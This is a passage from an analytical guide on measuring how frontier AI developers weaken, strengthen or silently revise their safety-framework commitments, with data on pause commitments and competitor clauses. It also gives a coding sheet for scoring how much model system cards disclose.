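The first step is to collect every version, which is hard because developers sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu stored each file with a hash (a short code computed from the file's contents, which changes if anyone edits the file) and found nine such replacements. Most only fixed minor things such as typos and links. But in March 2025, Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework, which covered models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones in existence, with a text that covered only models that exceeded them. Both texts are labelled 1.1, so a citation of "version 1.1" could refer to either rule.

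The analyst then lists the commitments in each version. Zhu defines a commitment as a statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A statement of present practice, such as "we test every model", counts as a full-strength promise, because readers of a policy can fairly take it as one. Definitions, descriptions of risks and reports of past tests are not commitments.

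For each commitment in the earlier version, the analyst looks for the passage in the later one that governs the same thing, even if the developer has moved or reworded it. The analyst then gives the commitment one of five codes. It is "retained" if it has not materially changed, "strengthened" or "weakened" if it has, "removed" if it has no successor, and "relocated" if it survives only in a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations. The analyst therefore needs to collect companion documents too. Commitments that appear only in the later version get a sixth code, "added".

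A change is material if it affects at least one of six things: the scope of the commitment, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how strongly the developer binds itself, how much it discloses, or what follows from a result. The strongest wording is "will", followed by "intend to", "may" and "recommend". Some changes make a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Zhu codes these as weakened and flags them as mixed, which biases the count towards weakening.

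Finally, the analyst reads only the developer's own account of the revision, which may be a changelog, an announcement post or a redline (a marked-up copy showing every edit). A change is "announced" if a reader of the account would know that this particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. It is "partially announced" if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. For example, Microsoft's changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the company will now discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six. A change is "silent" if the account does not mention it.

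### Calculate the silent revision rate

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account does not identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways, because people can reasonably disagree about partial announcements. Let $M$ be the number of material changes, $S$ the number of silent ones and $P$ the number of partially announced ones. Then

$$\text{strict rate} = \frac{S + P}{M} \qquad\qquad \text{lenient rate} = \frac{S}{M}$$

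Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026, from version 2.2 to version 3.0, contained 86 material changes. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and left 27 silent, which gives

$$\text{strict rate} = \frac{27 + 31}{86} = \frac{58}{86} \approx 0.67 \qquad\qquad \text{lenient rate} = \frac{27}{86} \approx 0.31$$

Anthropic announced some of the changes, including the removal of a promise to pause training. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to assess a model comprehensively if it represented a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the scale of training, or after six months of accumulated improvements. In version 3.0, Anthropic instead promised a Risk Report every three to six months. It announced the new schedule but did not mention that the fourfold trigger was gone. It left other changes unannounced, including the removal of a promise to keep a list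 of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its baseline.

Anthropic disclosed the rewrite in its policy's changelog, which calls the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. By Zhu's count, Anthropic's account of the changes ran to 14,274 words but contained only three separate items. Across the eight revisions for which developers gave an account, longer accounts had only a weak tendency to leave out less (a rank correlation of −0.24), while accounts with more separate items had a stronger one (−0.58). Eight revisions are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but a list of changes does seem more useful to a reader than an essay about them.

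The rate measures how visible the changes are, not whether they weaken anything, so a developer that openly scrapped every promise would score zero. xAI has no rate because it published no account of any of its four revisions, and Zhu leaves its 88 material changes out of the pooled figures. Counting them as silent would raise the pooled strict rate from 64% to 71%, so leaving them out makes the industry look slightly more open.

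### What the comparisons show

Zhu coded 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. In the table below, "weakened" includes removed and relocated commitments.

| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
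| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| xAI, two drafts of February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none | none |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | none | none |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | none | none |
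| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | none | none |

Of the 306 material changes developers made to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. This share remains a majority whether mixed changes are excluded (70%) or all counted as strengthening (about 58%).

The 75% excludes the 173 commitments that developers added. If they are included, the share of changes that weakened something drops below half:

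$$\frac{230}{306} \approx 0.75 \qquad\qquad \frac{230}{306 + 173} \approx 0.48$$

Additions and strengthenings then total about 250, slightly more than the weakenings. A developer could correctly quote the lower figure, and a critic could correctly quote the higher one.

The 75% is the better guide to whether developers respond more weakly to danger, because it describes what happened to promises they had already made, including promises to act when a model crosses a threshold. An addition offsets a loss only if it serves the same purpose. Anthropic's new duty to publish Risk Reports, for instance, improves disclosure, but it does not stop a training run as the old pause commitment would have. The best approach is to check each removed or weakened commitment for an addition that makes up for it. That way, a developer that replaces a rule with a better one of a different kind gets credit for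 it.

Neither percentage includes the commitments that developers left unchanged. Zhu's counts add up to 536 commitments in the earlier versions. A commitment that went through several revisions counts each time. Developers weakened, removed or relocated 43% of the commitments, strengthened 14% and left 43% materially unchanged. Weakenings therefore made up three-quarters of the changes, not three-quarters of all commitments.

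Some revisions went against the general direction. Google DeepMind's update from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026 strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. Meta's revision that month also strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened, and it added 57, a third of all the additions in the study. But one of Meta's eleven weakenings changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". In the count, this has the same weight as a change to a reporting schedule. Studies of how developers respond to threshold crossings should therefore look separately at commitments about what a test result obliges the developer to do. Zhu found 60 material changes of this type and has released the coding sheet, so others can check whether they strengthened or weakened the commitments.

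Developers were also less forthcoming about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, against 52% of strengthenings. The gap appeared in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes. It was especially wide in Google DeepMind's otherwise encouraging move to version 3.1, where all six weakenings were silent on the strict measure, compared with two of the ten strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the overall rates were nearly equal, at 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings. Developers therefore mentioned weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but were less likely to make clear what had changed and in which direction. This could be because people who write changelogs are keenest to describe their new ideas, or because developers wanted to play down the weakenings. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent.

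### How far to trust the counts

The main weakness of the study is that no human other than Zhu coded the changes. A Claude model did the first pass, and Zhu then adjudicated 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked the rest. The reliability checks also used Claude models. Agreement was high on whether a change was material and which way it went, but lower on whether the developer had announced it. In a sample of fifty commitments, agreement on announcement fell below the usual minimum even for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced, and the 70% and 52% figures depend on that distinction.

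Re-examining disputed rows lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but lowered the lenient rate from 53% to about 30%. The share of changes that weaken commitments barely moved, from 77% to 75%. An analyst should rely first on the direction of change, then on the strict rate, and use the lenient rate and the difference in silence only with caution.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the companies in the study. There is no obvious sign that the models' coding was biased in its favor, since they coded 93% of the traced changes in version 3.0 of its framework as weakenings, the second-highest share of any large revision. Still, human coders would remove the doubt, and Zhu has released the materials they would need.

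The main results also cover only twelve of the nineteen consecutive pairs of numbered or dated versions. Most of the pairs left out are smaller Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline showing the changes, and Zhu treats these as fully disclosed. They include versions 2.2 and 3.3, which Anthropic adopted just before it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Fable 5, so the 75% figure excludes the revisions closest to actual crossings.

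As a check, Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026. Of its five material changes, four were weakenings and one was an addition. The redline marks all five, but without it two would count as silent under the strict measure. In its changelog, Anthropic described the changes as "mostly clarificatory in nature". Readers can find every edit in a redline, but they still have to work out what each one does.

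Twelve pairs from seven companies are too few to support much comparison between companies or periods. The three revisions published before California began requiring developers to justify changes had a strict rate of 60%, and the five published afterwards had 67%. This gives no sign that the law improved matters, but the sample is too small to show that it made them worse.

### What weaker wording looks like

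Stelling and colleagues compared the wording of two revisions, one by xAI and one by Google DeepMind. The table gives examples from their comparison, along with a later xAI change that Zhu recorded.

| Developer and revision | Earlier commitment | Later commitment |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Have outside experts test its safeguards | "May" give outside experts or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications |
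| xAI, February to August 2025 | Notify law enforcement "immediately" | "We may notify" law enforcement |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | Deploy a model only if it lies less than half the time on the MASK honesty test | Apply qualitative criteria for acceptable risk |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | A safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming and new threat models | Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
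| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Review by named councils | Review by the "appropriate governance function" |

Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the MASK limit in August 2025. Ten months later, xAI deleted the numerical limit without publishing an explanation or replacing it with a better number. There may have been a good reason to delete it, for example if the test suited some kinds of model badly. But under the new wording, an outsider could no longer show that a model had failed.

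Google DeepMind also removed a number from its threshold for automated AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached the first level if AI progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0, whose announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened", compared progress with "historical rates" without specifying the period.

A smaller edit to the same sentence may matter more. The earlier wording covered a model that "can or has been used" to bring about such an acceleration, and the later wording covers only one that "has been used" to do so. Read literally, the later wording excludes a model that could double the pace of research until somebody has used it for that, so the threshold no longer warns of the acceleration before it happens.

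Some items in the table are less worrying than others. A company might stop naming its councils to avoid rewriting the framework after each reorganisation. Stelling and colleagues also selected changes that lowered the companies' scores. In the same two revisions, Zhu counted 34 weakenings, 17 strengthenings and 15 additions. A table of quotations is useful for showing what a weakening consists of, but judging the overall direction requires the full count.

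### What happened to the pause commitments

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in two stages. Zhu found an announcement only for the second, and an analyst who read only the changelog would have missed the first. In 2023, the company committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. In October 2024, it changed this commitment for models that needed ASL-3 safeguards it could not put in place immediately. For those models, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve stopgap measures that were faster or simpler, provided they gave the same level of assurance.

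Version 2.2 still had a firm rule for training. If a model in training proved as capable as one that required the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic would pause training until it met the standard. The opening summary also described the policy as Anthropic's commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

In version 3.0, Anthropic removed the general commitment and promised to delay in two situations only. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research:

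- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

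These promises do not cover the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which less careful competitors are close behind. They also do not cover the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, where the company promises to maintain protections but not to wait if better ones are not ready. Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 that it had met the automated research threshold did not by itself oblige it to delay anything. Versions since 3.1 add that the company may pause in other cases. The current wording is that it "would strongly consider" doing so, and "consider" is two rungs below "will" on Zhu's ladder.

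Meta's change is harder to classify. Under version 1.1, Meta would not release a high-risk model, but would work on mitigations to bring the risk down to moderate. Under version 2, it may deploy the model once mitigations have brought the risk down to moderate, provided it has strong evidence that the mitigations will withstand attack. A company following either rule could end up releasing the same model. Zhu counts the change as a weakening because the default has moved from withholding the model to deploying it, but also marks it as mixed. Meta announced the change clearly in its changelog.

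OpenAI has kept its rule to halt development at the Critical threshold. The changes to OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks that most affect pausing are in the clauses about competitors.

### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a developer consider what other companies have released when deciding how to respond to a danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) collects the clauses of the forum's six members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A clause's effect depends on where it applies in the if-then rule.

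OpenAI's clause lets it lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI added the clause in April 2025 and listed it in its changelog. If OpenAI uses the clause, an analyst should be able to find and record the public statement.

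As of 2025, Meta's clause was part of the threshold. A model counted as dangerous only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a model that merely matched what other companies' models could do would not cross the threshold. This is a problem for anyone keeping a list of crossings, because there would be no declaration or required response to record in the table.

In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It could also lower the security level for a model no more capable than widely available ones, if those models had not demonstrably caused severe harm. In version 3.0, it also allowed comparisons with competitors to inform deployment decisions. Stelling and colleagues and Zhu both treat this as a new provision and a weakening.

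Anthropic's case is the most instructive because the company reversed its default. Under the older policy, it had to apply the required safeguards but could reconsider them if another developer passed, or was about to pass, the same threshold without equivalent measures. Even then, it would have kept more conservative safeguards than that developer and argued for regulation. Under version 3.0, it has to delay only if it has good evidence that it is ahead or that its competitors are careful.

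Both versions depend on what competitors do, but the new one is considerably weaker. The difference matters most when Anthropic does not know what its competitors are doing. The old rule kept the safeguards in force in that situation, whereas under the new one Anthropic makes no promise to delay. Anthropic expects to lack the information "in many cases" and to have to use its best judgement.

### The charge of moving the goalposts

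Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause. The panel called this "moving the goalposts". Zhu's comparison largely supports the finding for Anthropic. The evidence is more mixed for Meta, and OpenAI's framework still includes a halt, with an exception.

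Anthropic has defended its rewrite at length. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Models had approached thresholds without clearly passing them. Quick biology tests could no longer show that a model was safe, but did not show that it was dangerous either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
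- **The political climate.** Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Some of the protections needed at higher levels might be impossible to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called its highest security level "currently not possible".

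The first reason is a good argument for rewriting the thresholds, but it does little to justify dropping the pause. Anthropic says it applied the safeguards as a precaution in ambiguous cases, so the old rule was still workable. The third reason explains why Anthropic would not want to promise a particular level of security, but a pause commitment is meant for when the safeguards are not ready. If they may be impossible to build, Anthropic would give up more by promising to wait for them, and the promise also becomes more important.

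Anthropic's argument about competitors does bear on the pause. It says that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the world may be less safe. An Anthropic executive put this more bluntly to TIME, as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument may well be right, but it depends on how far a pause by one company would slow the others and how much good the company does by staying at the frontier, and there is little evidence on either. Anthropic also gave up the commitment in anticipation of a situation that, it acknowledged in version 3.0, "has not yet arisen".

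Anthropic's own experience is one reason to doubt the change. The company says its old policy pushed it to build better safeguards, including the filters it developed to meet the ASL-3 standard. It hopes the new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which it will grade itself, will have the same effect. But the new goals are not binding, whereas the filters were a condition of release. It won't be clear whether public goals work as well until Anthropic has developed later models under them.

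Commentators also disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Holden Karnofsky, defending the rewrite in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the episode as a matter of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. He notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them. Karnofsky is right that the text allowed revisions, but a commitment that the company can revise whenever it becomes burdensome is much weaker evidence of what the company will do than a binding one, and that applies to the new commitments as well.

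On balance, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments the company would not follow in practice. But it worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

Whether or not the trade was wise, the record should list this revision as two separate changes. Anthropic has fewer obligations to act because it dropped the general pause commitment. It also has to disclose more, through the Risk Reports and their external review.

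The Frontier Model Forum makes a more general case for flexibility. A static threshold, fixed at one date, gives everyone a clear benchmark. But it could put a developer at a disadvantage if competitors use weaker safeguards, and it doesn't reflect changes in threats, which sometimes happen for reasons unrelated to AI. The alternative is to judge each model by its marginal risk, meaning what it adds to the dangers that already exist.

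The forum also acknowledges the main problem with marginal risk, which it calls "risk creep". Suppose each developer may release a model if it adds no more than 5% to the existing level of risk. If ten releases each add exactly 5%, the total becomes

$$1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$$

times the original, although every developer followed the rule. A fixed ceiling of 20% above the starting level would have stopped the fourth release. The figures are invented, but any rule of this kind allows small permitted increases to compound. The forum suggests that developers could commit to matching the strictness of the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to do the same, though this would not prevent a collective decline.

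The argument against static thresholds could also justify only some of the changes, such as OpenAI's competitor clause or a threshold that accounts for new public tools. It does not justify xAI changing "immediately" to "may", or Google DeepMind removing a number from its definition of acceleration. Changes like these need their own explanations, which developers have mostly not given.

The charge of moving the goalposts is strongest when a company redefines a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic has revised its automated research threshold twice since version 3.0. In April 2026 it specified that AI would have to double the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not just researchers' productivity. On 8 July it added that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic explained that the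 threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration, and that steady progress might simply continue as before.

That is a fair point about the threshold's purpose, and Anthropic explained the July change in detail. Still, both changes settled an open question by choosing the reading that makes the threshold harder to meet. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's models as of 15 July, a week after the second change. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The models were close enough to the threshold for its exact wording to matter, and they were not clearly below it even under the narrower wording.

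## Score how much system cards disclose

Most people who want to know how close a model is to a capability threshold have to rely on its system card. If a developer discloses less in each new card, its response to crossed thresholds becomes harder to check, which counts as a weakening even if its safeguards stay the same. Detecting this requires a scoring method that gives similar results no matter who uses it.

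### Why page counts mislead

A system card's length is easy to measure, but it mostly depends on how many subjects the card covers. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, has more than 120 pages. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from that August, has only about 22 because it was an addendum for an updated version of Opus 4. The joint card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A score based on length would misleadingly show Anthropic's disclosure falling sharply in the summer of 2025 and then rising past its earlier level. Most of the Opus 4 card also has little to do with capability thresholds. About 16 of its pages concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while others cover subjects such as political bias and the model's possible welfare.

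A verbal grade is somewhat better. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits Anthropic with a "high level of detail" on biological and chemical tests and Google DeepMind with a "moderate" level, and lists no such tests for DeepSeek's R1. But two people could easily disagree about what "high" means, and a company could leave out several important details and still get the same grade.

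### The coding sheet

The analyst fills in the eight-item sheet below once for each combination of card and danger. A card scores zero on any item where it doesn't earn at least half a point.

| Item | Half a point | Full point |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | Names the main tests and the danger they concern | Also gives the number of questions or tasks, and a sample |
| Results | Gives a score or finding for each main test | Also gives the number of runs and explains the margin of error |
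| Drawing out full ability | Lists the prompting methods and tools | Also gives the limits on time, attempts and computing power |
| Human baseline | Compares the model with people, or explains why not and offers another comparison | Also describes the people and their working conditions |
| Deciding score | Gives thresholds for individual tests | States which results together would have changed the decision, and whether the developer fixed this beforehand |
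| Safeguard tests | Reports how the safeguards performed against this danger | Also describes the attacks, the effort behind them and any that succeeded |
| Remaining uncertainty | Admits uncertainty | Names specific doubts and says how they affected the decision |
| Timing | Appears after release | Appears by the first day outsiders can use the model |

The first five items and the seventh are simplified from STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. STREAM also awards one point, half a point or nothing. McCaslin and colleagues consider a card good enough for independent scrutiny only if it earns full marks on every criterion. The criteria measure reporting rather than test quality, so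 a developer could score well with poor tests if it described them fully enough for readers to notice the flaws.

STREAM's first version covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It does not cover trials with human participants or red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous abilities. This gap is bigger than it was in 2025, because Anthropic now bases its judgement about new weapons mainly on red-teaming. The sheet therefore applies the same items to trials and red-teaming, and adds safeguard tests and timing. It leaves out the names of outside testers, which should be measured separately.

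Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, combining some of its criteria to leave 23. Eight criteria were fully met by at least one card, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No card even partly met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing in detail how the developer drew out the model's abilities, and stating what evidence would have overturned the conclusion.

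Such omissions can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts had faced a harder format on one test. OpenAI gave o3 an easier version of a virology test, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so a reader of the card would have seen no progress. On the harder version that the test's makers later recommended, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

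The sheet scores what a developer discloses about its tests, and analysts should not use it to compare the test results. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.6 August Update* that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with its latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

### Check that two coders agree

Two people should code each card separately and note the passage behind each score. Before they discuss their differences, they should calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

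$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of scores on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they code five cards, which gives 40 scores, and agree on 32 of them, or 80%. If each coder awards half a point half the time, and zero and one a quarter of the time each, then

$$p_e = 0.25^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.375 \qquad\qquad \kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.375}{1 - 0.375} = 0.68$$

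A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The basic formula treats scores of 0 and 1 as no further apart than scores of 0 and 0.5. A weighted version counts larger disagreements more heavily, so it is the better choice here. If kappa is low for one item, the coders should rewrite that item's rule and score the item again.

Reed and colleagues did most of this. Two analysts coded most of the tests separately, all three authors settled the differences together, and they invited the companies to object. But they reported no measure of agreement, so readers can't tell how often the coders differed before the discussion. In *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers sorted 730 recommendations about AI evaluation into categories, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.865 and 0.895. Coders of system cards may agree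 less, since they have to judge whether a description is detailed enough as well as what it is about.

### An early and a late card compared

Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos 5.1 both deal with the danger that a model will help skilled, well-resourced groups develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic concluded both times that the model was below its threshold. (The threshold has changed. In 2025 it concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, and it now concerns replacing rare experts.)

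The scores for Opus 4 below come from its system card. Those for Mythos 5.1 come from Anthropic's summary of its findings and the outside review by MCNAIR, so they are minimum scores that a full coding could raise. "Open" means that these two sources do not settle the item.

| Item | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 0.5: biology questions, computational tasks and red-teaming by one expert, but no sample question | At least 0.5: red-teaming by experts and non-experts, and automated tasks |
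| Results | 0.5: an average of 0.45 ± 0.08 on the questions, with the margin unexplained; four of six tasks clearly below the bar | At least 0.5: shortcomings in strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and technical guidance |
| Drawing out full ability | 0.5: a version without safeguards, biology tools and refined prompts, but no computing limits | At least 0.5: for one task, two hours of tool use, a GPU and a million tokens |
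| Human baseline | 0.5: none yet for the questions, but their makers expected experts to score about 10% | At least 0.5: people had two to three hours for the same task |
| Deciding score | 0.5: bounds for the tasks, but no rule for combining the results | Open |
| Safeguard tests | 0.5: the new safeguards blocked every harmful answer in a rerun of biology prompts | Open |
| Remaining uncertainty | 1: doubts about the questions and leaked answers, and their effect on the conclusion | At least 0.5: "some uncertainty" |
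| Timing | 1: published on release day | Open |
| Total | 5 out of 8 | None yet |

Giving Opus 4 half a point for drawing out the model's full ability is generous. Under STREAM's stricter rule, Reed and colleagues gave none of the three cards they scored even partial credit for this.

For Mythos 5.1, the disclosure of computing limits is a real improvement, and it allowed MCNAIR to find a possible flaw. In one task, the model had to design RNA sequences. By MCNAIR's figures, a million tokens cost $50, whereas two to three hours of a specialist's time would cost

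$$2 \times \$150 = \$300 \quad \text{to} \quad 3 \times \$250 = \$750$$

MCNAIR estimated that people had 2–10 times the model's resources, so the model may be more capable than its result suggests. If Anthropic had not disclosed these limits, it would have avoided this criticism. The number of complaints about a card is therefore a poor measure of how much it discloses.

The most important open item is the deciding score, the result that would have led to a different decision. According to *Section 2*, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on whether a model passes preset thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic may have good reasons for this, but it makes the deciding score harder to identify. A later card could gain half a point for disclosing computing limits and lose half a point on the deciding score, leaving the total unchanged even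 though outsiders had lost the more valuable information. Analysts should therefore publish the score for each item.

### Whether the evidence supports the conclusions

A system card can contain many results and still give readers little reason to accept its conclusion. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that developers' evaluation reports mostly did not support their safety claims. He kept a more detailed record on his website, AI Safety Claims Analysis.

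His main complaint was that the companies did not explain how they reached their conclusions from the results. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make biological threats. Yet o3 scored close to the maximum on one of its four biology tests and matched or beat experts on the other three, and OpenAI did not say what result would have shown that the model had crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind published only multiple-choice results to support its claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic gave thresholds for many tests, but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests had determined its conclusion.

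Stein-Perlman also suspected that the companies were underestimating their models. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, success on one set rose from 5% to 100%. He acknowledged picking such examples to make his point, so they don't show how common the problem was.

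He called some of Anthropic's thresholds absurd, and for one of them simple arithmetic bears him out. For Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and people who could also use the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic considered an improvement of up to 2.8 times acceptable, and one of 5 times a significant additional risk. But nobody can score more than 100%, so the largest possible improvement was

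$$\frac{100\%}{25\%} = 4$$

The model could not have reached the upper threshold however capable it was. Anthropic gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, the model could not have reached it either, because the largest possible gain was 75 points.

The actual result was also below the lower threshold, but Anthropic decided it was close enough to justify stronger safeguards. That decision was cautious, but a reader could not have predicted it from the published thresholds, so the sheet gives only half a point for thresholds on individual tests.

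Anthropic's 2026 system cards address part of the criticism. For known weapons, the company no longer claims that its newest models are below the threshold, so readers need evidence about its safeguards. For new weapons, at least one outside group, MCNAIR, could follow the company's argument using public evidence, and it agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below the threshold.

The argument still depends heavily on a few people's judgement. MCNAIR noted that the exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. It also found that Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for this threshold since 28 May. MCNAIR reviewed only one model and one threshold, so its conclusion does not apply to OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's cards.

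Reuel and colleagues found a related problem in ordinary benchmark results that both a developer and an outside party had reported. The outside parties gave 16.6% of the basic settings needed to reproduce the results, and the developers gave none. Most of these benchmarks don't test dangerous abilities, which suggests that developers omit methods generally, not only when the subject is sensitive.

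### Missing and late cards

Three launches in 2025 drew criticism because the developers published no card on release day.

| Model and release | Card | What the company said | What it has done since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March | Short card on 16 April, 22 days later; fuller version in June | The release was experimental, and a card would follow | Published safety documentation for Gemini 3, but not its further evaluations of an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think |
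| GPT-4.1, 14 April | None | It was not a frontier model, so it would get no separate card | Added some of the model's safety results to a public web page |
| Grok 4, 9 July | 20 August, 42 days later | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities; the results were not public | Published documentation for Grok 4.1 |

Google's explanation does not justify a delay, because people could already use the model. The timing item therefore counts from the first day of public access, even if the release is labelled "experimental" or "preview". Reed and colleagues date the fuller Gemini report to 27 June, 94 days after public access began.

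OpenAI's explanation is more reasonable. If a company has already tested a more capable model, a weaker one may add little danger. But the company decides what counts as a "frontier" model, so it should name the stronger model and publish the comparison. Anthropic's addendum for Opus 4.1 is a workable compromise because it reports new test results in a short document and leaves the background to the earlier card.

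A missing card scores zero on every item. This means that the developer disclosed nothing in a card, and says nothing about whether it tested the model. A late card needs two sets of scores, one for release day and one for the day the card appeared. On release day, Grok 4 would have scored zero even if xAI had already finished every test in the August card. (California has required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model since January 2026, so a missing card can now also be a breach of the law.)

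Analysts should also keep the release-day copy of each card. Anthropic revised the Opus 4 card in July and September 2025, and the September revision corrected wrong numbers for a coding test. Such corrections are welcome, but scoring only the current version would credit the company with information that readers did not have at release.

### What a shorter or vaguer card can mean

When a score falls from one card to the next, the developer may have withheld hazardous detail, dropped a test that had stopped being useful, or moved the material to another document. The analyst should check these explanations before recording a real loss of disclosure.

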